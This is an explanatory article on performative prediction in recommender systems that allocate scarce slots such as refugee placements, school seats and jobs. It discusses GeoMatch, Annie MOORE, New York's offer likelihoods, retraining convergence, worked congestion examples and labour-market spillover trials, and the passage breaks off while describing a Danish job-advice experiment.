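# Performative prediction in recommender systems that allocate people to places or slots

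## Systems that recommend places, schools and jobs from predicted outcomes

A recommender system is software that predicts which options will suit a person and shows those first. Most recommend things that do not run out, such as films or songs, but some recommend slots, which only a limited number of people can take, such as a refugee placement in a region, a school seat or a job vacancy. Migration authorities, resettlement agencies, school districts and public employment services have used or tested such systems. The predictions are based on records of how earlier people fared in each place. When many people follow the recommendations, the places fill, competition rises, and the old records predict outcomes less accurately. This is an example of what computer scientists call performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcomes it concerns.

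Global Refuge, a US refugee resettlement agency with affiliates in more than 50 cities, began using GeoMatch in April 2023. GeoMatch is a placement tool from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. According to the lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, the tool can point staff to a city because someone with a similar history did well after settling there. Suppose an agency's records include eight Swahili-speaking mechanics who went to the same mid-sized city over five years, and six of them soon found work. A model fitted to those records might give the next such mechanic a 75% chance of finding work there. This is sound advice for one person. But if the agency sends forty in a single year, they will all apply to the same few garages, and the 75% may be too high because it is based on years when only one or two arrived. It could also be too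 low, since forty compatriots can pass each other job leads. The records do not show which effect would be larger, because they include no year in which forty mechanics arrived.

### From records to recommendations

These systems all fit a statistical model to past records of who went where and what happened to them. The model predicts an outcome pᵢⱼ for each new person *i* at each place *j*, and a rule turns these predictions into recommendations.

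The Swiss version of GeoMatch uses a separate model for each of Switzerland's 26 cantons, according to *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). Each model is a set of gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model uses a refugee's gender, age at arrival, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language to predict the share of the next three years that the person would spend in work if placed in that canton. Refugees who arrive together go to one canton, so the tool averages the predictions for the adults in a family.

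Annie MOORE, a tool for the US resettlement agency HIAS, uses less data. Ahani (*Analytics for Refugee Resettlement*, 2022) fitted its model to data on 2,486 refugees to predict whether each would have a job within 90 days of arrival. The inputs include personal characteristics and the national unemployment rate. Only seven of the agency's twenty local affiliates had received at least 200 refugees. Ahani pooled the other thirteen, so a refugee's predicted chance of having a job is the same at all thirteen.

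Neither tool takes as input the number of similar people the agency is sending to the same place. In both tools, pᵢⱼ is a single figure for one person in one place, regardless of where everyone else is sent.

### The assignment problem

Capacity is the number of slots a place has. Write cⱼ for the capacity of place *j*, and let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if person *i* goes to place *j* and 0 otherwise. The assignment problem is then to

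maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every person (nobody gets two places) and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every place (no place takes more people than it has slots).

Take three people and two places. North has one slot and South has two. The entries are predicted chances of finding work.

| | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
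| Caro | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A system that ranks the places separately for each person recommends North to all three. If all three could go, the expected number of jobs would be 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.40 = 1.55, but North has only one slot. If the slot goes to Ana, who has the best chance in North, the total is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 1.20. If it goes to Caro, the total is 1.15. The best assignment gives the slot to Ben, whose chance of a job would fall the most in South, and sends the other two South, for a total of 1.40.

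Ana therefore goes to the place that suits her less, because this makes the total higher. Critics of GeoMatch in the Netherlands object to this feature. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 documents that Dutch authorities had released under freedom of information rules, and concluded that the system puts aggregate optimisation ahead of individual opportunity. In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, Alajak says that a region goes to whichever refugee has even a slightly higher chance of earning more there. That does not always happen under the plain sum above, where Ana has the higher chance in North but Ben is placed there. The objection still holds, because maximising the total does not guarantee anyone the place that suits them best.

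In practice, families need several things at once, such as housing, school seats and language classes, and each affiliate has a limited supply of each. Ahani shows that linear programming, a fast standard method, solves the problem when every family uses one unit of a single resource. With several resources it becomes a knapsack problem, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

People also arrive at different times. If Ana arrives in January and Ben in March, a system that optimises each batch separately gives Ana the slot in North and ends the year at 1.20. A later version of Annie MOORE assigns a value to keeping each slot open for later arrivals. In Ahani's tests on past arrivals, it reached over 98% of the employment attainable with perfect foresight, while batch-by-batch methods reached less than 90%. The Swiss tool handles the same problem by simulating the expected caseload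 and choosing the canton that least disrupts later placements.

None of this makes pᵢⱼ depend on how many people go to the same place. The capacity constraint stops a third person from going to South's two slots, but if the two who go there apply for the same job, their predicted chances are still 0.50 and 0.35, as if each had gone alone. Congestion is the fall in each person's chances when more people head for the same slots, and it can occur well before a place is full.

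### Who turns the advice into a placement

How much a recommendation affects where people end up depends on who makes the final decision. The adoption rate, which is the share of people who act on a recommendation they receive, varies widely between settings.

In refugee placement, an official acts on the refugee's behalf. Swiss placement officers saw one recommended canton per case and could accept or override it. They followed 97% of the recommendations, so predictions in such a system become placements almost automatically. Refugees' preferences counted only in narrow cases, such as close family ties or health needs, and the law restricts later moves between cantons.

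School choice leaves more to families. New York City's eighth-graders choose among more than 900 high school programmes and submit a ranked list. The city then runs deferred acceptance, which works in rounds:

- Every student applies to the first programme on their list.
- Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
- Rejected students apply to the next programme on their lists, where they may displace someone whom that programme was keeping.
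- When no rejected student has a programme left to try, the provisional places become final.

The city also shows each applicant an offer likelihood, the predicted chance that a given programme would admit them. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, report that "High" means a chance of at least 99% and "Low" means less than 1%. The portal warns applicants who have no "High" programme on their list. A recommendation changes a student's school only if the family adds the programme and every programme above it on the list turns the student down. In a trial of personalised recommendations, 16.4% of applicants who received them ranked at least one recommended programme. In the comparison group, 10.5% ranked at least one programme that they would have been recommended. An applicant's offer likelihood depends on other families' lists,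 because a programme's last seat goes to a weaker applicant when fewer strong ones apply.

Job search is even less coordinated, since no central step matches applicants to vacancies. A public employment service can suggest occupations or vacancies, but job seekers decide where to apply and employers choose among the applicants. The service can limit how often it recommends a vacancy, but people who never saw the recommendation may also apply.

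### Forecasts and causal effects

An accurate model can still mislead an agency that acts on its predictions. Suppose officers have long sent the best English speakers to one city, but the records don't include English ability. Refugees in that city do well, and the model correctly predicts that new arrivals there will too, as long as the officers continue this practice. Once the tool starts sending people who speak no English there, its predictions fail, because the earlier refugees did well due to their English rather than the city. Such gaps in the records are common. The Swiss register, for example, does not record education, work history or command of the local language.

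What a placement decision needs is a causal effect, the difference that the place would make to this person. Statisticians write Yᵢ(j) for the outcome that person *i* would have at place *j*. Each person has one such potential outcome per place, and the records show only the one for the place where the person went. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, use past US placements to estimate what other placements would have produced, and they set out conditions under which such records suffice:

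- **Ignorability.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, past placement had nothing to do with how they would have fared in each place.
- **Positivity.** Every place that the algorithm picks for a person had some chance of receiving that person in the past.
- **No interference.** One person's outcome does not depend on where other people go.

Refugee placement satisfies ignorability unusually well. The US agency in that study had placed refugees without family ties in a way unrelated to their expected outcomes, and the ordinary Swiss procedure doesn't use employment predictions. Ahani excluded refugees with relatives in the country from the Annie MOORE data because their networks give them advantages that other refugees lack. Records of school and job choices satisfy ignorability less well, because people choose for reasons that aren't recorded. Offer likelihoods avoid part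 of this problem, since the city can rerun the match on any set of lists and see who gets in. But they predict admission, and whether a student would do better at the school is a separate causal question.

When many people follow a recommender, the condition of no interference is less likely to hold, and past random placement does not solve this problem. Data from random placement shows how a Swahili-speaking mechanic fares in a city when the agency scatters such mechanics across the country. Predicting what happens after forty go to one city would require a model in which Yᵢ(j) also depends on everyone else's placement, and data in which those placements varied. Quotas limit the problem. Switzerland fixes both the total number of refugees per canton and the balance of several national groups, so the tool cannot overload a canton, though it can still change which members of each group go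 there.

### Systems in use in late 2026

*Location matching on shaky grounds* (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025) identifies four major tools for placing refugees. GeoMatch and Annie MOORE predict outcomes. Match'In and Re:Match, both piloted in Germany, compare refugees' stated preferences and needs with what municipalities offer, without predicting outcomes. The table lists the prediction-based systems with the best-documented use.

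| System | Who runs it | Predicted outcome | Latest reported status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer likelihoods, New York City | New York City Public Schools | Admission to a programme | All high school applicants have received them since the 2024–25 cycle | Chiang and colleagues |
| GeoMatch, Switzerland | State Secretariat for Migration | Share of three years in work | Pilot as of mid-2025 | Strasser Ceballos and Kern |
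| GeoMatch, Netherlands | Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) | Finding work | "Trial phase" since 2025 | Alajak and colleagues |
| GeoMatch, United States | Global Refuge | Work 90 days after arrival | Pilot as of mid-2025 | Strasser Ceballos and Kern |
| Annie MOORE | HIAS | Work within 90 days of arrival | Pilot as of mid-2025 | Strasser Ceballos and Kern |

Only New York's system clearly reaches its whole market, which had about 72,000 applicants in the 2024–25 cycle. The Swiss authority stopped enrolling cases in its trial in June 2023, and it is unclear whether its officers still use the tool. The Dutch project could become the largest of the refugee systems. COA expects GeoMatch to help place more than 35,000 refugees a year across 35 labour market regions, and Utrecht University reports that the agency plans to roll it out on a large scale despite the criticism.

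The American tools have lost most of the caseload they were built for. According to the International Rescue Committee's page *How have the Trump administration's policies impacted refugees?*, the administration suspended resettlement and terminated agency contracts. Walker (2026), in *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country*, found that all but five of the refugees admitted in fiscal year 2026 came from South Africa. Annie MOORE's original model was trained on data about people who arrived between 2010 and 2016, when the mix of nationalities was quite different. HIAS still works with newcomers, according to its *United States* page, but it is uncertain whether it still places anyone with Annie MOORE. Global Refuge's use of GeoMatch is weak evidence about employment predictions, because the first version only sped up the paperwork and balanced numbers between sites,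 and the Immigration Policy Lab described employment recommendations as a planned update.

GeoMatch has more listed partners than listed users. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* page lists Norway's integration directorate as a partner, and Alajak and colleagues also list Mexico and Sweden. In their report on the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues list pilots of outcome-based matching in Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada.

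The evidence that recommendation tools are still in use in late 2026 is weaker for Chile's schools and for job seekers, although studies show that the tools reached real users in both cases. Chiang and colleagues cite Neilson's 2026 work on information and recommendation tools in Chile's school choice system, where the tools caused congestion of their own. They also cite a French project in which Behaghel and colleagues worked with the public employment services on recommendations that account for congestion, and a large Danish experiment by Altmann and colleagues with online job search advice.

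## How a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, so the visitor is more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts a road will be quiet sends drivers there, which makes the road busy.

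Predictions in hospitals can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The paper contrasts these with models of readmission, where a high estimate prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. When a system recommends slots, a promising forecast tends to be self-defeating because it draws more people to the slot and causes congestion.

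### Whether a published forecast can come true

Herbert Simon (1954), writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, used the same mathematics to answer Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the people affected never see, from public ones, which can change events. They then asked when a public prediction can still be correct.

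In a hypothetical town, each newcomer's chance of finding a job is 0.8 − 0.006*a* when *a* newcomers arrive. The authorities publish a forecast ŷ of that chance, and 100ŷ people come, so the actual chance is R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0.8 brings 80 people, whose chance is 0.32. A forecast of 0.2 brings 20 people, whose chance is 0.68. A forecast of 0.5 brings 50 people, whose chance is 0.5, as forecast.

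The general argument shows that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome responds smoothly:

1. Measure the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and write R(ŷ) for the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes ŷ.
2. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be below it. If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be above it.
3. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ therefore starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower.
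4. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

Mathematicians call a forecast that comes true after people respond to it a fixed point. A fixed point may not exist if the response to the forecast is discontinuous. For example, if all 100 people come whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and nobody comes otherwise, the chance is 0.8 after any forecast of 0.5 or lower and 0.2 after any higher one, so no single forecast comes true.

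Three decades later, Grunberg still thought the result applied broadly, writing in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct version exists in principle for most self-defeating public predictions. But Jordan had found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

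Even where a correct forecast exists, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding it requires knowing the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the town above, the correct forecast rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 if only half as many people respond. Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. With enough hermits, as in traffic, people's own corrections lead to a stable outcome, which a forecaster can predict publicly without knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, a forecast that everyone believes comes true, and the forecaster's main problem is credibility. Newcomers who want to avoid competition resemble hermits, while those who want to live near compatriots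 resemble trackers.

### A model and the data it produces

The 1954 theory concerned a single published number. A recommender system makes a separate prediction for each person, and its developers refit the model as new records arrive. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to this setting.

Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model: D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a record *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

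PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ).

θ appears twice in this formula, since changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes against which they count as right or wrong. This leads to two separate standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that its own use produces, no other model has a lower loss. Refitting it to those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all models, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

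An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how the two differ. A coin carries a label X, either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin's actual probability of heads is ½ + 0.2X + 0.1θX. The last term is the performative effect, which makes heads slightly more likely when the model predicts a higher probability of heads. The table shows three models and their predictions for coins labelled +1.

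| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once the model is in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before its use | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2020 |
| Performatively stable | 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2006 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2000 |

The stable model's predictions match the outcomes exactly. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads but has a lower average error, because the overstatement pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty and makes it easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. These rules are designed to reward honest forecasts, but for each one there are cases where the only self-consistent prediction does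 not earn the best score.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. A model can fit current conditions better, which they call learning, or move people towards conditions in which the loss is smaller, which they call steering. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to replace it, even when another model would do better if deployed.

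### When repeated retraining converges

The usual remedy for a model that has stopped fitting is to retrain it on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues ask whether repeatedly retraining a model ever settles. In the coin example, each refit sets θ to 0.2 plus a tenth of its previous value, so the sequence runs 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and quickly approaches the stable value.

Their main theorem gives a general condition. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

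ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between data sets is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change a little.
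- γ is the strength of the loss function's curvature. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its lowest point, so the data pin down the best model firmly.

Suppose the current model is a distance *d* from the stable one. Using it produces data that differ from the stable model's data by at most ε*d*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves upward with strength γ, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)*d*, so the refitted model is within that distance of the stable one. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge to the stable model.

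Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. They also prove that when the loss is well behaved and ε is small, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. Mild feedback therefore does little harm as measured by the chosen loss.

The condition fails when a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the outcome. In another example, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½, and 0 if it predicts ½ or more. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Even the smallest change in the model reverses the outcome if the prediction crosses ½, so no finite ε describes the response. A recommender that sends everyone to the place with the highest prediction has the same kind of threshold. When two places have nearly equal predictions, a change of a tenth of a percentage point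 can redirect every newcomer.

### One hundred newcomers and two towns

Suppose 100 identical newcomers go to either town A or town B. Town A offers good jobs but few of them, so each newcomer's chance of work is 0.8 − 0.006*a* when *a* newcomers go there. Town B absorbs people more easily, and the chance there is 0.5 − 0.001*b* when *b* go there. In past years officials sent 20 to A and 80 to B. The chance of work was 0.68 in A and 0.42 in B, so about 47 people found work.

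A model fitted to those records predicts a 0.68 chance of finding work in A and a 0.42 chance in B, regardless of who else goes there. Both figures are correct for past years. But when the system recommends A to everyone and they all go, the chance in A falls to 0.20 and only 20 people find work.

Its developers then refit the model. The latest figure for A is 0.20, and the old figure for B is still 0.42, so everyone goes to B. The chance of finding work there is 0.40, and 40 people find it, more than the year before but fewer than before the system existed.

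If nobody goes to A any more, the model keeps its prediction of 0.20 for A and continues to send everyone to B. Its prediction for B is now accurate, but its prediction for A remains untested. If one or two people go to A anyway, for instance to join relatives, their chance of work is about 0.79. If they find work and the model gives those few results enough weight, it sends everyone to A again, and the cycle repeats.

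At only one split do both towns' predictions come true while neither town looks better than the other. Setting the two chances equal gives

0.8 − 0.006*a* = 0.5 − 0.001(100 − *a*),

so *a* is about 57. Everyone then has a chance of about 0.46, and about 46 people find work. This is the stable split. A model that predicts 0.46 for both towns is accurate, and no newcomer could do better by switching. The system does need a way of breaking the tie, such as sending each person to A with a probability of 57%.

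The best split instead sends about 36 people to A, because that maximizes the expected number of people in work, 40 + 0.5*a* − 0.007*a*², where *a* is the number of people sent to A.

| Allocation | People in A | Chance in A | Chance in B | Expected number in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 20 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 47.2 |
| First model | 100 | 0.20 | Nobody goes | 20.0 |
| Refitted model | 0 | Nobody goes | 0.40 | 40.0 |
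| Stable split | 57 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 45.8 |
| Best split | 36 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 48.9 |

The stable split puts too many people in A because each newcomer's own chance of finding a job doesn't include the harm to everyone else there. When 57 people are in A, one more has a 46% chance of finding a job but lowers the expected number of jobs among the others by about a third of a job. In B, the reduction is about a twentieth of a job. Moving one person from A to B therefore raises the expected total by about 0.3 jobs, even though that person's own chance stays the same.

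An allocation can therefore be worse than the one it replaced even when the predictions are accurate. The stable split has 1.4 fewer people in work than past practice, which used no predictions. Accurate predictions also need not produce the best split. Predictions of 0.58 and 0.44 would be correct at the best split, but only if officials held that split fixed, because a newcomer who saw those figures would choose A.

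Choosing the performatively optimal model would not help if the loss is squared error. Among models that give one figure per town and send everyone to the town with the higher figure, the one with the lowest squared error predicts 0.20 for A and a lower figure for B. It sends everyone to A, which is the worst allocation in the table, and 20% of them find work, as predicted. Its average squared error is 0.16, compared with about 0.24 for correct predictions at the best split. Its error is low because failure is so common in A that it is easy to forecast.

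*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) separates these aims by using different losses. Squared error is low when forecasts are correct, whatever the outcomes are. If *y* is 1 for a person who finds work and 0 otherwise, the loss 1 − *y* penalises unemployment regardless of the forecast. Under that loss, the best split puts about 36 people in A.

The towns also show that retraining converges only if people respond weakly enough to the predictions. Suppose that 50 people would choose each town if the predictions were equal, and that one more person chooses A for each percentage point of advantage in its predicted chance. Starting from the historical records, the numbers in A over successive years are 76, 37, 64, 45 and 59, before eventually settling at about 53. If two people move for each percentage point, the numbers soon swing between everyone and almost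 no one. Retraining converges only below about 1.4 people per point. Each extra person in A narrows its advantage by 0.7 points, so with a stronger response each correction is larger than the error it corrects.

### Valid predictions at poor equilibria

Until recently, theorems on how to find stable models assumed smooth responses to predictions. That excluded many ordinary rules, such as a school's policy of giving extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removed this restriction for cases in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the personal characteristics the model uses.

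The result concerns multicalibration, a demanding form of validity. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance succeed. A multicalibrated forecaster is also calibrated within many groups, such as older people or people from a particular region. Here the forecaster has to be multicalibrated on the outcomes that follow from its own forecasts.

Perdomo's method starts with an online algorithm, which makes one forecast at a time and learns the outcome before making the next. Some of these algorithms stay calibrated even if an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the worst outcome for it. Such an algorithm therefore also stays calibrated when people merely react to forecasts. One of them checks its past errors in similar cases for each forecast it could make now. If the errors show that its forecasts were too low for every possible choice, it predicts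 1, and if they were too high for every choice, it predicts 0. Otherwise it searches for a forecast at which the past errors cancel out. After *n* rounds, the final predictor uses one of the *n* earlier versions, chosen at random for each new person. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, and it needs about as much computation as ordinary supervised learning.

This goes further than the 1954 argument, which showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. It also handles cases where the outcome's probability jumps as the forecast changes, by choosing the forecast at random. In Perdomo's example, a yes-or-no event has probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is ½ or less, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster that chooses at random between ½ and a number just above it is right on average.

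In the same example, the randomising forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast can have. A forecast of 0 would make the event's probability 0.01, and a forecast of 1 would make it 0.99, so either would have an error of only 0.01. Perdomo proves that multicalibrated predictors are performatively stable for yes-or-no outcomes, so a forecaster looking only at the resulting data has no reason to abandon the coin-toss forecast. A forecaster can therefore pass every statistical check on its own results and still leave people in a situation that a different forecast would have changed.

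This artificial example shows that poor equilibria are possible, but not how common they are. It also shows that an agency cannot justify an allocation merely by the fact that its predictions came true.

### What accuracy means when predictions guide allocation

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin use two cases to argue that accuracy becomes ambiguous once officials use predictions to decide who gets what.

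Suppose caseworkers use a predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place on a training course. If they treat people at high risk as hopeless cases and give the places to others, the people at high risk stay unemployed, partly for lack of training, and the predictions look accurate. In another case, based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model predicts that patients with asthma are less likely to die, because doctors used to send them straight to intensive care. If doctors now admit only patients with a high predicted risk, they will send asthmatics home, and more of them will die. Testing the model on past records would not reveal this failure.

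The pneumonia case also shows how choosing a prediction for its accuracy can harm patients. If a model predicts a high risk of death for asthmatics, they get intensive care and survive. If it predicts a low risk, doctors send them home and more of them die. Only a moderate prediction comes true, because it leads to moderate care and a moderate death rate. That prediction is the fixed point described in 1954, but patients fare worse under it than under a high prediction that proves wrong.

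Zezulka and Genin also reject the opposite approach, in which modellers choose whatever predictions lead to the best results. Caseworkers who suspect that a risk score is meant to manipulate them may stop trusting it, which would change its effect again. Zezulka and Genin also object that the approach presupposes agreement on the goal, when officials may still be arguing over whether courses should go to those most in need or to those most likely to benefit. The caseworker example is invented, so how quickly trust would break down in practice is an open question.

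Their alternative is to predict potential outcomes, one for each possible decision. A caseworker would see a jobseeker's risk of unemployment with training and without it, instead of a single risk. People with different goals can use the same pair of numbers. In earlier work on Swiss records, the two researchers found that jobseekers at high risk had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them. Giving those jobseekers priority would have narrowed the gap between men and women without raising average long-term unemployment. A plain risk score does not show how much difference a course makes, so it cannot identify who would gain the most.

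Kim and Perdomo reach a similar design mathematically. They model the probability of a good outcome for a given person under each decision, and they show how to learn a usable approximation from data in which the decisions were random. One such model can be used for many goals without retraining. GeoMatch and Annie MOORE already have this form. But a person's chance of work in town A still depends on where the other people go. In the two-town example, with 99 other people, it ranges from 0.20 to 0.79.

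### When one person's outcome depends on where others go

Perdomo's 2025 result and Kim and Perdomo's method both assume no interference between people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that finite resources break this assumption. A school that gives more help to one student may have less left for another. People also compete for slots, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to slot allocation.

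The original framework is more general because D(θ) describes the whole population's response to a model, which can include crowding. But it treats the response as a single step and does not separate the effect of a person's own recommendation from the effect of other people's. It also requires the same model to produce the same data each time. If only 50 newcomers arrive in the two-town example, the first model still sends them all to A, but their chance of work is 0.50 instead of 0.20. A change in the adoption rate would have a similar effect. An agency would therefore need a different D(θ) for each number of arrivals and each adoption rate.

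Another gap in the basic framework is its assumption that people have finished adjusting before anyone collects the new data. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, while borrowers may take years to adapt to a new lending model. They know of no real-world data set that records how outcomes change across a range of deployed models. Research relies instead on simulated responses, often added to real but static data.

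For slots, the natural fix is to replace the fixed chance pᵢⱼ with pᵢⱼ(nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of people sent to place *j*. In the two-town example, data from the failed years show how each town's chance changes with the number of newcomers. Town A's chance was 0.68 with 20 newcomers and 0.20 with 100, a fall of 0.006 per person. Town B's was 0.42 with 80 and 0.40 with 100, a fall of 0.001 per person. A model that included the number of newcomers could fit both lines and calculate that about 36 people should go to A. Without that number, the model would register Town A's decline but could not link it to how many people were sent there.

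Real records would be much less clear. The true difference between B's two years is two percentage points, but with groups of this size, chance alone could easily shift the measured difference by seven. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of job outcomes, because a hundred people who arrive in the same town in the same year provide only one observation of what happens when a hundred people arrive.

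## Competition for vacancies when many job seekers get the same advice

To learn how a person's chances of finding work depend on how many others pursue the same jobs, researchers need many separate markets in which that number varies for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Two large trials, one in France and one in Denmark, created this variation by randomly setting the share of unemployed job seekers in each area who would get help. In both, some of the benefit to one job seeker came at another's expense, but different groups lost out in each trial.

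### What an ordinary trial compares

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers give advice to half the participants and compare how the two halves fare. This comparison requires no interference, meaning that advising one person does not affect another's outcome. Job seekers violate this condition because they apply for the same jobs. When an advised person gets a job that would otherwise have gone to an unadvised one, the researchers count one more success in the advised group and one more failure in the unadvised group, although the number of people in work has not changed.

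Let Y(*t*, *s*) be a person's expected outcome, such as the chance of finding work within a year. Here *t* is 1 if the person receives advice and 0 if not, and *s* is the treatment intensity, the share of people in the market who receive advice.

- The direct effect is Y(1, *s*) − Y(0, *s*), the difference that advice makes to one person while everyone else's advice stays as it is.
- The spillover is Y(*t*, *s*) − Y(*t*, 0), the difference that other people's advice makes to someone whose own treatment stays the same.
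- The effect of full rollout is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which compares a market where everyone gets advice with one where nobody does.

Full rollout combines the direct effect on a lone recipient with the spillover on that recipient once everyone else has advice too:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)].

A trial that gives advice to half the job seekers in a single market estimates Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½), where the first argument is whether a job seeker gets the advice and the second is the share of job seekers who get it. The effect of full rollout is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), and the trial measures neither of those outcomes.

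Suppose 100 people compete for 40 jobs. Employers fill all 40 whether or not anyone gets advice, and a person who gets advice is 1.5 times as likely to be hired as one who doesn't.

| Who gets advice | Chance with advice | Chance without advice | Direct effect | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Half | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 40 |
| Almost everybody | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 40 |

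In a trial that advised half of job seekers, the advised group's chance of finding work would be 16 percentage points higher than the unadvised group's. Half of that gap would arise because the unadvised group's chance fell from 40% to 32%. If the employment service then advised everyone, each person's chance would return to 40%, the same as before the service existed. Each person would still benefit from taking the advice, because anyone who went without it would have only a 27% chance. Users' satisfaction is therefore not evidence that the service has put more people in work.

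Falling pay can shrink a gain in the same way. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) simulates a market for freelance labour in which a reminder encourages active freelancers to take a second job. The reminder raises revenue a great deal if prices are held fixed, but the gain from reminding everyone is much smaller once the extra supply lowers the market price.

Researchers can separate a treatment's direct effect from its spillovers by randomising in two stages. They first randomly draw the share of job seekers to treat in each market, then draw which job seekers get the treatment. Comparing treated with untreated people in the same market gives the direct effect at that share. Comparing untreated people across markets with different shares gives the spillover on them, and the same comparison among treated people shows how the benefit changes as more people are treated.

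### The Danish experiment

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) used this design on all 92,098 people in Denmark who were drawing unemployment insurance benefits on 17 March 2019. Recipients have to log in to the public employment service's website at least once a week, and each keeps a profile there of the occupations they want to work in. The researchers put two information cards on each person's main page and varied what the cards showed.

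One group saw the number of open jobs within 50 kilometres in the occupations on their profiles. A second group saw up to three recommended occupations that were not on their profiles, and a third saw both. The control group saw only general cards about using the website.

The recommendations were based on records of where unemployed people had found work between 2013 and 2016. For each occupation, the researchers listed the five other occupations that people had most often moved into, leaving out those with too few vacancies or with educational barriers. Everyone with the same occupation on their profile therefore got suggestions from the same short list, regardless of how many other people were seeing it.

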